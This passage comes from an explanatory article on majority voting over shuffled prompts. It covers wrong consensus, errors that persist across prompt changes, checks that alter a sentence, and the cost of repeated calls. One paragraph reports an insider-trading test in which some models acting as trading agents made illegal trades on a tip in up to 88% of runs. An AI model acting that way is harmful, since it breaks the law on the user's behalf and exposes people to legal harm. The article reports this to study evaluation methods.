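Voting can raise accuracy more on an easy question, where the most likely answer is correct, than it can lower it on a hard one, where the most likely answer is wrong. On a hard question, the correct answer is less likely than the leading wrong one, so its probability is below 50% and voting loses less than 50 points. On an easy question with four options, the correct answer can lead with a probability just above 25%, so voting can gain almost 75 points. In Bahuguna's data, the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains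 were 66 and 70.

On six questions of an invented ten-question test, a model is right 20% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. On the other four, it is right 60% of the time. A single answer is right 36% of the time on average. With enough votes, the majority answer is wrong on the six and right on the four, so the score rises to 40% even though voting lowers accuracy on most of the questions.

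Voting can also lower average accuracy, as it did for one of the two invented models in the previous section. For Qwen, voting hurt accuracy on 60.3% of the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside to test predictions made in advance, and average accuracy fell slightly, from 31.82% to 31.79%.

The rates of 56.6% and 65.7% mostly reflect how hard the test was for these models. A question counts as hurt whenever the model is sometimes right but the vote is wrong, even if a single answer was right only 2% of the time. Bahuguna's figures imply that Qwen's vote was wrong on 125 of the 198 questions, and that voting lowered accuracy on 112 of those. For Llama, the vote was wrong on 136 and lowered accuracy on 130. If a model's vote is right on 90% of a test, voting can hurt at most about 10% of the questions.

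### Where a wrong consensus comes from

When most of 50 answers to a question are the same wrong answer, the model may have a stable preference for that answer, so that even independent draws would often produce it. Alternatively, the answers in a set may be linked by something beyond that preference. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's records to estimate how much of the agreement a stable preference can explain.

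For each set of 50 answers with a wrong majority, they used the same model's other results for the same question to estimate how often the model was right and how its wrong answers were distributed. They then simulated sets of 50 independent answers with those probabilities and kept the sets whose majority was wrong. Coverage, their term, is the average agreement in these simulated sets divided by the average agreement in the real ones. A coverage of 100% means that a stable preference reproduces all of the observed agreement.

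For GPT-4.1 on the science questions, the reported figures imply an average agreement of 87% in the real wrong majorities and 79% in the simulated ones. In another simulation, which spread the wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options, agreement was below 40%. Most of the wrong consensus therefore came from a preference for one wrong option. Across all combinations of GPT-4.1 model and prompt type, coverage was 81% to 93% on the science questions but 59% to 78% on the AIME problems.

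The shortfall on AIME may come from how the data were collected. Because Ding's participants wrote their own prompts, the simulation predicts the answers to one person's prompt from the answers to other people's. If the leading wrong answer changes with the wording, the simulated answers will be more scattered than the real ones. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a preference that varies from one set of answers to the next. On AIME, this produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed agreement. Such variation is more than enough to make up the shortfall, but this simulation overshoots by too much to describe the data well.

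Zhang and colleagues then collected new answers from five open models, using one fixed procedure, a temperature of 0.7, and four sets of 32 answers per question. Coverage was between 100% and 106% for every model on both tests. The excess over 100% comes from estimating each preference from a limited number of answers. When they ran the same calculation on simulated data with known preferences, the excess disappeared.

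With the prompt held fixed, a stable preference and independent draws were enough to reproduce the wrong consensus in these five models. Bay and Yearick likewise found that repeated answers to an unchanged prompt behave almost exactly like independent draws.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that either the models or the methods could explain the difference in coverage, because all the GPT-4.1 answers came from the course and all the open-model answers came from the controlled procedure. Four of the open models also answered only 1% to 5% of the AIME problems correctly. The fairest comparison is with Qwen3.5-122B, which was right 22% of the time, within the range of the GPT-4.1 models. Its coverage was 104%.

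How well the shuffled-prompt vote works depends partly on whether a preference for a wrong answer survives a change to the prompt. In the GPT-4.1 mini records, Zhang and colleagues paired results for the same question and found that the majority answer differed in 40% of the science pairs and 82% of the AIME pairs. The results in each pair came from different participants, whose prompts and software could both differ, so these figures can't isolate the effect of wording. They do suggest that a wrong majority on a maths problem often depends on the particular set-up, which fits the earlier evidence that wrong answers vary more when there are many possible answers.

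### Reasoning and model size

Most of the models above don't reason in writing by default, but the leading current models do. Comparing two models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they also differ in size and training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning from the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

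The full study has 74,944 answers, eight from each of eight model versions for each of 1,171 problems. Half come from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each tested with reasoning on and off. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Unlike the wrong-answer collision defined earlier, this measure ignores correct answers, so it doesn't automatically fall when a model makes fewer mistakes.

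| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 37.9% | 50.9% | 29.7% | 48.7% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 14.1% | 26.3% | 9.6% | 19.3% |
| AMC (competition maths) | 21.8% | 25.3% | 16.3% | 59.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 65.0% | 77.1% | 60.9% | 74.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (up to ten options) | 60.1% | 74.8% | 59.0% | 77.1% |

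In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. This could partly be because a reasoning model fails on fewer and harder problems, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems that both modes had answered wrongly at least twice. Nine comparisons had enough problems left, and in all nine, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on. The excluded comparison, the 32B model on AMC, had shown an unusually large difference. Several of the individual differences are too uncertain to rely on, so the evidence is mainly their consistency.

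Reasoning also made wrong majorities much rarer. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On MATH-500, turning reasoning on raised the 8B model's plurality accuracy from 89.4% to 96.4%. Users of reasoning models can therefore expect fewer errors overall, but when a model is wrong, its answers are more likely to agree with each other.

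Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. When a model's greedy answer was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer.

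Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. All nine models date from 2024, and none of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the rates for the strongest current models are unknown.

### What agreement is still worth

Agreement does help predict whether an answer is correct. We can measure this as we did for stability, by the chance that a correct majority answer has higher agreement than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues found that this chance ranged from 61% to 85% in the GPT-4.1 records.

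Althoubi found higher scores for the Qwen3 models. On MATH-500, the scores were 92% to 94% with reasoning on and 95% to 96% with it off. On the other four tests combined, they were 81% to 83% with reasoning on and 87% to 89% with it off. On GPQA Diamond alone, reasoning made almost no difference, and scores for all eight model versions ranged from 61% to 80%.

Lucky guesses limit these scores on multiple-choice tests. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, scored 61% on this measure on GPQA Diamond and got 38.6% of the answers right. If it knew the answers to a share K of the questions and guessed the rest at random, then 0.386 = K + (1 − K) × 0.25. K would be about 18%, and just over half of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Agreement can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even a perfect signal would score only about 74%. The true limit may be lower, because real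 models also have partial knowledge.

The share of high-agreement answers that are wrong depends partly on how hard the questions are, so a user can't work it out from a good ranking score alone. In Ding's records for GPT-4.1 on the science questions, about 83% of the correct majorities and 71% of the wrong ones had at least 80% agreement. The model was wrong on slightly more than half of the questions, so nearly half of its high-agreement answers were wrong. If the same two rates held on a test where 95% of its majorities were correct, only about 4% of its high-agreement answers would be wrong. The chance that an answer with 80% agreement is wrong can therefore differ greatly between easy and hard questions, and users often don't know which kind they have asked.

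The probability that the model gives to its answer is another possible source of information. Bahuguna found that when Qwen's answer differed from the most common one, it favoured its chosen letter over the next best by median odds of at least 780 million to one. The model's reasoning has apparently settled the answer before it writes the letter. Across different questions, these probabilities were slightly higher for correct answers, but they didn't show which of several conflicting answers to the same question to trust.

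Althoubi tried giving more weight to votes that such signals marked as more reliable. The study compared seven weighting methods with a plain vote, across eight model versions and five tests. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple testing. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time.

### Votes among different models

Other models might outvote errors that come from one model's own stable preferences. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models the same 305 multiple-choice questions, once each at temperature zero. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That average overstates the overlap between models if it includes questions that only one model missed, since those would automatically count as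 100%.

The most common answer among the 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, so Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. That is true only for someone who already knows which model is best. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and their average score was 74.6%. It also counted every model equally, including the two weakest, which scored about 58% each.

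At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this overstates what a better way of combining the answers could achieve. With 15 models and four options, some model will often pick the correct answer by luck. A few of the hardest questions were also unfair. Some depended on a document the models hadn't received, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That figure covers every question Qwen consistently got wrong, including those that the much larger Llama got right. Manrique and colleagues looked only at models that had failed, on questions with just three wrong options.

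Ding compared models from different companies. On 46 of the science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both missed, and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Given how often each model chose each letter, chance would produce a match on only 27% to 38% of shared misses. Two models that miss the same multiple-choice question therefore tend to choose the same wrong option, but when one model misses a question, the other often answers it correctly.

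A second model can therefore help catch errors that a single model repeats. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* reports that when one model's samples agree, other models disagree with it more often if its answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect errors from a model's internal representations. For self-consistent errors by Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the classifier ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 79% of the time. Adding a second model's representations of the same answer raised this to 87%.

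Some errors go undetected even when models from different companies agree. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models were wrong on the same six of Ding's 46 questions. On one of the six, all four chose D where the answer key lists B, though the key may be wrong.

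## Answers that survive changes to the prompt and are still wrong

Taking a majority vote over shuffled prompts can reveal an error only if some orders lead to the error and others don't. If something causes the same error in every order, the votes agree on the wrong answer.

A false belief can lead a model to give the same wrong answer even when the prompt changes. Asked who was first to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, a model may name Rosa Parks. Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier, but Parks is far better known. The prompt contains no facts to rearrange, and the error comes from what the model learned in training.

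A misleading sentence can have the same effect. Suppose someone adds "A volunteer worked out the total as 510 dollars" to the library problem. If the model relies on this sentence wherever it appears, the answer will be 510 in all 720 orders.

A model can also misread the question, and this error can survive shuffling because the question stays in the same place in every version. One model was asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie. It answered that the mouse would probably ask for a glass of milk, which is what happens in a well-known picture book. The correct answer was that mice shouldn't eat food high in fat and sugar.

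### Errors that persist across prompts

The answers about Rosa Parks and the mouse came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of 16 open models that Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They varied the prompt around each question in eight sets of factual questions. For TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, they put six worked examples in 50 orders. For Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, they put the five answer options in 20 orders. They took each model's most probable option, so random sampling didn't add to the differences. Neither test reordered sentences of fact, so the results show only that errors can persist through similar changes.

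For each question, Ganesh and colleagues calculate the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produce the same answer. They call this probability self-consistency, but it is unrelated to the voting method of that name. A question is prompt-agnostic if the probability is at least 0.8 and prompt-sensitive if it is lower. In a vote over 20 versions, the top answer needs at least 18 votes for the question to count as prompt-agnostic. The invented library vote, which split 14, 4 and 2, has a probability of 0.54 and is clearly prompt-sensitive.

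They found that most errors on TruthfulQA were prompt-agnostic, while errors on Med-HALT varied much more with the prompt. Two of their published figures give a minimum for the number of stable errors. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average accuracy of 39.3% on TruthfulQA and changed its answer at least once on 17.1% of the questions, so it gave the same answer every time on the other 82.9%. No more than 39.3% of the questions can have been answered correctly every time, so at least 43.5% got the same wrong answer in all 50 versions.

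| Question set | Model | Average accuracy | Answer changed at least once | Same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 39.3% | 17.1% | at least 43.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33.0% | 21.8% | at least 45.2% |
| Med-HALT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% | at least 34.4% |
| Med-HALT | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% | at least 4.6% |

On Med-HALT the two models were about equally accurate, but Llama-2-13B-Chat changed its answer on twice as many questions, so shuffling the options would flag more of its errors. Across all 16 models, the minimum on TruthfulQA ranges from 44% to 64%. These rates are extreme because TruthfulQA targets popular myths and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

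Some stable errors also reflect a faulty question. One Med-HALT item asks for a diagnosis from an image that the model never receives.

Outside information can correct a stable error, and agreement may fall when it does. In one item, Llama-3-8B-Instruct mostly chose a continuation in which a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992. Two versions of the prompt produced the same answer with probability 0.82. The researchers then added a Wikipedia search, which found the right document for only some wordings. For those, the model corrected the year to 1989, so the probability of a match fell to 0.45.

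Ganesh and colleagues also examined four automatic error detectors, which score an answer using the model's probabilities or internal representations. The scores differed significantly between prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six. The researchers conclude that the detectors measure consistency, not correctness. That is too strong in general, because the detectors did distinguish correct from incorrect answers in those six comparisons, but none of the six was on TruthfulQA. On questions about misconceptions, these detectors, much like a majority vote, tend to miss wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

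Consistency can be a poor guide to correctness in newer models too. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something that met a stated condition and then judge whether it did. The models whose two responses agreed more often also reproduced more of a set of physician-validated clinical mistakes. This correlation comes from only ten models and concerns agreement between producing and judging, not between prompt versions. Still, it is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone.

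### A red herring in every version

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, used 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems to measure the effect of red herrings, which are passages that look relevant but leave the correct answer unchanged. Each problem had one version with a red herring, typically about 37 words long, and one without. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, with and without a request for an explanation.

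The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The accuracy of the exception, Claude Sonnet 4, barely changed but was only average, so a model can be stable under this test without being especially reliable.

Akimitsu also scored how stable each model's answer was over the five runs. The score is 1 if the answer never changes and drops by 0.2 for each change.

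| Type of model | Number of models | Accuracy without red herring | Accuracy with red herring | Change in stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | −0.015 |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | +0.009 |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | +0.017 |

Reasoning models lost about as much accuracy as the others, but their answers became slightly less stable. Models with no reasoning mode lost 14 points of accuracy, while their answers became slightly more stable. Akimitsu concludes that such models settle on a single wrong answer. But stability rose by only 0.017, which means one fewer change of answer in about every 12 sets of five runs, and the stability score counts correct answers as well as wrong ones. There is clearer evidence that accuracy can fall by 12 points or more while stability hardly changes, so someone who monitored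 only the agreement between runs would miss the drop.

The written explanations did little to help detect wrong answers either. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the reasoning shown 85.9% of the time without the red herring and 84.6% with it. The red herring also lowered accuracy most on the problems that the models rated as easiest, by 17.6 points in the easiest quarter and 6.1 in the hardest. Part of that difference arises because the hardest quarter contains more problems that the models never solved, even without the red herring.

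The exam didn't reorder the problems, so it can't show whether shuffling would have helped. Shuffling might help if a passage misleads a model only in certain places. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a note naming a wrong option to questions for Qwen3.5-27B and varied where the note appeared in the prompt. The note's position mattered more than the channel it came through, such as a system message or a user message. A vote across shuffled prompts could therefore split over a misleading sentence, but only if enough of the orders put the sentence where it does no harm.

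Deleting a suspect sentence is a more direct test. If the sentence is irrelevant, the vote should be the same without it. If the vote changes, the sentence needs checking, though the change doesn't establish which answer is right.

### Changing a sentence that should change the answer

An answer can also be stable because the prompt has little effect on the model's output. A program that always printed "no" would have perfect agreement on every yes-or-no question. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) warn about this possibility in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, and one of their results may be an example. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on WiC, a set of questions about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Any two wordings of a question got the same answer 85% of the time, but the model's F1 was only 11 out of 100. Random guessing would score around 50, so the model probably gave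 the same answer to nearly every question.

Shuffling a prompt tests whether the model's answer stays the same when the correct answer hasn't changed. To detect a model that ignores the content, a user also has to edit the prompt so that a different answer is correct, then check whether the model's answer changes.

Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, tested both with four small open models and four sets of 230 questions. GPT-4o mini edited each question, and Gemini 3 Flash rated the strength of the edit from 0 (it shouldn't affect the answer) to 3 (it clearly favours a different option). The ratings correlated closely with a human annotator's (0.89).

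Most of the models usually changed their answer after a strong edit. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama-3-8B did so 84% of the time. It also changed its answer after about 16% of the edits that shouldn't have mattered, and across all the tests the rate for such edits was often above 20%. On a set of sports questions, Llama-3.2-3B responded much less to the content, changing its answer only 12.6 percentage points more often after strong edits than after negligible ones. Le and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised some of the original questions in training.

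An edit can look dramatic but test nothing, such as changing "bacon is a meat" to "bacon is a vegetable" in a line of reasoning where the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. In one existing collection of altered reasoning steps, more than half of the alterations were rated too weak to justify expecting a new answer.

These results suggest a companion to the shuffled-prompt vote, which could be called an altered-sentence check:

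1. Choose a sentence that the answer depends on, and change it so that the correct answer must change too.
2. Work out the new answer, or at least how far and in which direction it should move.
3. Run the altered prompt in the same orders as the original and compare the two votes.
4. As a control, reword the same sentence without changing its meaning, and run that version as well.

The control is necessary because small models often change their answers after harmless edits. If the harmless rewording shifts the vote as much as altering the fact does, the shift isn't evidence that the model used the new fact.

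In the library problem, sentence B could become "The library owns a third as many atlases as novels." There are now 20 atlases and 30 cookbooks, so the majority answer should change from 470 dollars to 20 × 5 + 30 × 8 = 340 dollars. If it is still 470, the model is probably not using sentence B.

The check can work even when the user doesn't know the correct total. The alteration removes ten atlases, and therefore ten cookbooks, so the cost must fall by 10 × 5 + 10 × 8 = 130 dollars. Suppose the model had voted unanimously for 710 because it assumed there were ten more cookbooks than novels, instead of ten more than atlases. If it repeats that mistake, its new answer will be 20 × 5 + 70 × 8 = 660. That is only 50 dollars lower, which reveals the error.

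A different alteration would have missed the error. Raising the price of rebinding an atlas from 5 to 6 dollars moves the correct answer from 470 to 500 and the wrong one from 710 to 740. Both rise by 30, so the model would pass the check. The altered sentence has to affect the step that may be wrong, so for an important problem it is worth altering several sentences in turn.

The check also works only if the prompt contains a fact that determines the answer. The question about the bus seat contains no such fact, so the only remedy is to compare the answer with a reliable source.

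### What a majority hides

Even when a majority answer is right, the other votes can contain information the user needs. Average scores can hide changes in the same way, as they did for the reordered school problems. In a test described in *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 both before and after the researchers relabelled the options, but 11 of its answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. The other 39 answers stayed the same, of which 34 were right and five were wrong.

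Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this pattern in much newer models. They put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before each question, using ten different passages. Each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it. The table shows some of their results in percentage points. They adjusted the last two columns for the changes that random sampling alone would produce.

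| Model and question set | Accuracy without added text | Change in overall accuracy | Average change per question, ignoring direction | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA Diamond | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
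| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA Diamond | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but it lost about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions and made up for this on the others. Overall accuracy did change for some other models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA Diamond, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on a set of short factual questions.

A majority vote would miss many of these losses. If a model's accuracy on a question falls from 90% to 70%, the correct answer still wins the vote easily, but someone who later calls the model only once will get a wrong answer 30% of the time instead of 10%.

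Written reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut the loss on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro from 19.7 points to 6.4. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at high effort, its new calculation errors largely disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule, which are the kinds of error that shuffling is least likely to expose.

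The affected questions also differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes in accuracy was 0.00, so a second model would often be unaffected on questions where the first one fails. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted the size of the change in its accuracy, but not the direction.

An answer that stays the same under one kind of prompt change may still change under another. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that a model can be stable when a question is paraphrased but unstable when its options are reordered. A unanimous vote across shuffled prompts therefore shows only that the answer is stable under reordering.

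Minority votes matter most when a behaviour is harmful even if it is rare. In an insider-trading test, seven models acted as a trading agent that receives an illegal tip. The testers ran each version of the scenario 300 times, and the versions differed only in surface details such as names, wording, formatting and minor figures. Three models never made the illegal trade in some versions but made it 70% to 88% of the time in others. Llama-3.3-70B made it 43% of the time when the company was called Meridian Partners and 88% of the time when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. The GPT and Claude models in the test always refused.

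A majority vote on the Meridian version would classify the model as obeying the law, although it broke the law in more than 40% of runs. For this kind of question, researchers should report how often the behaviour occurs in each version, including the worst one.

A vote over a small number of runs can also miss a rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in 3% of runs, there is a 54% chance that 20 runs will contain no example of it. When none of the 20 runs shows the behaviour, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. With no examples in 300 runs, that limit falls to 1%. Both limits apply only to prompts like those tested, and changing the company name in the prompt might change the rate.

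For ordinary questions, minority answers can help locate a mistake. In the invented library vote, the prompt orders that produced the four votes for 710 pointed to the cause of the error. A report of "470, with 70% agreement" would leave those orders out. Listing every answer with its vote count and the orders that produced it takes little extra space.

### Training a model toward its own majority

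If answers vary between versions of a prompt, a developer could train the model to give its majority answer every time. Hejabi and colleagues do this without an answer key. They put each question into 4 to 15 wordings and keep it for training only if one answer gets more than half of the votes. They then train the model to give that answer under every wording. They also train its output on wordings where it is less confident to be closer to its output on the wordings where it gave the majority answer most confidently.

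Over 11 sets of classification questions, this raised the average F1 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by 8.9 points and the probability that two wordings drew the same answer by 11.6 points. Training on the majority answer alone produced nearly all of the benefit, with gains of 8.4 and 11.7 points. When the researchers trained the model on one question set and tested it on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 such pairings.

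The method depends on the majority answer being right often enough, and it cannot detect when that answer is wrong. Hejabi and colleagues acknowledge that the majority may be wrong on small or unbalanced datasets. On WiC, a dataset about word meanings, training raised the agreement of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 59.5% to 65.1%, while its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. On the first part of ANLI, which tests whether one text follows from another, agreement rose by 25 points and F1 by 4.

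Like the order-blind designs, such training can make a later vote less informative. On WinoGrande, a set of two-option questions about what a word in a sentence refers to, the same Llama model's F1 rose from 52.2 to 66.8 and its agreement rose from 80.9% to 98.9%. If its accuracy was close to its F1, the trained model was still wrong on about a third of the questions and gave the same wrong answer under almost every wording, so varying the wording would expose almost none of its remaining mistakes.

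## What the check costs

Every vote is a separate call to the model, and providers charge for each call by the token, with one price for input (the prompt) and a higher one for output (the reply). Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens and each answer has 500. One call uses 2,500 tokens. A vote over 20 orders uses 40,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, or 50,000 in all. At the December 2026 rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, that comes to:

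| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One call | 20 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.036 | $0.72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.018 | $0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.009 | $0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00045 | $0.009 |

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same input and output prices as Fable 5.2. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate reply, which would cut the cost of the Fable 5.2 vote to $0.36.

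Output makes up a fifth of the tokens in this example but more than half of the bill, so written reasoning can raise the cost sharply. Judging by figures from Li and Li, Qwen3-14B, a small reasoning model, wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer on MATH-500. At that length, 20 votes from Fable 5.2 would cost $3.52.

A thorough check also takes more than 20 calls. A control that repeats the original prompt adds 20, and the altered-sentence check adds 40, with 20 for the altered prompt and 20 for its harmless rewording. With 500-token answers, all 80 calls to Fable 5.2 cost $2.88. That is a small expense for one important question, but checking 10,000 questions would cost $28,800.

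### Prompt caching

Prompt caching lets a provider reuse its work on the opening of a prompt. Because attention is causal, two prompts that begin with the same 1,500 tokens produce the same computations for them. OpenAI stores these intermediate results and reuses them when a later request starts with the same text. The model has to process everything after the first difference again, even sentences that both prompts contain.

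Repeating one prompt therefore gets the full benefit, while a shuffled prompt benefits only up to the first sentence that moves. On Fable 5.2, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reading it back costs 0.025 times. The table gives the cost of 20 calls, assuming that 1,500 of the 2,000 prompt tokens are fixed and that every later call finds the stored text:

| Arrangement | Input | Input and output |
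|---|---|---|
| No caching | $0.32 | $0.72 |
| Same prompt every time, all of it cached | $0.03 | $0.43 |
| Shuffled prompt, fixed text first and cached | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Shuffled prompt, cache point after the shuffled text | $0.40 | $0.80 |

The last arrangement costs more than no caching because each call incurs a charge for storing a version that no later call uses. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* warns about this mistake and notes that its automatic setting can also cause it. The fix is to put the fixed text in its own block at the start of the prompt and set the cache point at the end of that block. OpenAI also advises placing stable instructions and reference material first.

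The question should stay at the end even though this prevents caching. It is usually short, so moving it would save little, and Ok and Lee found that models did much worse when a passage came after the question.

Prompts below a minimum length get no caching discount. The minimum is 512 tokens for current Claude models and 1,024 for GPT-5.6 and later, so the library problem is far too short. Longer prompts may not get the discount either. AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* describes automatic caching as best effort, so even an identical prompt may miss the cache.

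The model generates a new reply to each call even when the prompt is cached, so a control made of repeated cached calls still measures sampling noise.

### How many orders to run

Running a prompt once in each of the 120 possible orders of five movable sentences would cost $4.32 on Fable 5.2 without caching. Ten sentences have 3,628,800 orders, which would cost about $131,000 to run. With more than a handful of sentences, a user has to sample the orders and accept some error in the result.

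If an answer's true share of the votes is a, the standard error of its share in a sample of n votes is √(a(1 − a)/n). With a true share of 70% and 20 votes, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 10 percentage points.

| Votes | Standard error at 70% | 95% interval if 70% of the votes agree | Chance that the 70% answer wins outright against one rival with 30% | Cost on Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
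| 10 | 14.5 points | 40% to 89% | 85% | $0.36 |
| 20 | 10.2 points | 48% to 85% | 95% | $0.72 |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 56% to 81% | 99.8% | $1.80 |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 60% to 78% | over 99.9% | $3.60 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many votes. Twenty votes are usually enough to find the most common answer when it has a clear lead, but they measure agreement only roughly. For example, 80% agreement in the control and 70% in the shuffled vote differ by less than one standard error with 20 votes each. Making that gap twice its standard error would take about 150 votes in each group.

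The formula also fails when the vote is unanimous. It gives an error of zero, even though 20 matching answers don't rule out the model answering differently up to 14% of the time.

### Stopping once the winner is certain

A user who only wants the winning answer can often stop before the last call. The exact rule from Li and Li ends the vote as soon as the remaining answers cannot change the result. The leader must be ahead of every rival by at least the number of calls left, or by one more if that rival would win a tie. When the possible answers aren't known in advance, the leader must also have more votes than there are calls left, in case a new answer takes all of them.

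With a limit of 20 calls, the invented library vote could stand at nine votes for 470, three for 710 and one for 440 after 13 calls. Seven calls remain, so 710 could still win with ten votes. If the next answer is 470, it has ten votes with six calls left. At most, 710 can then reach nine, 440 can reach seven, and a new answer can reach six. The vote can stop after 14 calls, saving 30% of the calls.

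Li and Li applied the rule to stored votes from five small models, with 16 calls per question. It saved 28% of the calls on MMLU-Pro and 30% on a set of school maths problems, without changing any winning answer. The rule doesn't assume that votes are independent, so it works equally well for shuffled prompts.

No exact rule can save more than half of the calls. Before half have been made, the leader has fewer votes than there are calls left, so another answer could still win. The savings approach this limit only when the votes are nearly unanimous. Li and Li prove that as the maximum number of calls grows, the fraction saved approaches m/(1 + m), where m is the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the runner-up. With probabilities of 70% and 20%, m is 0.5 and the saving is a third. With 59% and 41%, the saving is only 15%. The rule therefore saves least on contested questions,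 where a user might want more votes.

Exact stopping keeps the winner of the full vote, whether or not that answer is correct. If 710 had led by the same margin, the vote would have stopped at the same point.

Stopping early also loses information about stability. When the library vote stops at ten out of 14, the agreement so far is 71%, but the full vote could have ended anywhere from 50% to 80%. Because a run of matching answers triggers the stop, the agreement at that point also tends to be too high. Anyone using the vote to measure order sensitivity should make all the planned calls.

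### Statistical stopping rules

A statistical rule stops the voting when the leader is probably the model's most likely answer, even though a rival could still overtake it. Adaptive-Consistency, a rule from 2023, compares the two leading answers, assuming at the start that every split between them is equally likely. It stops when the leader has at least a 95% chance of being the more likely of the two. After n matching votes and no others, that chance is 1 − (1/2)^(n+1). This is 94% after three votes and 97% after four, so the rule stops after four unanimous votes.

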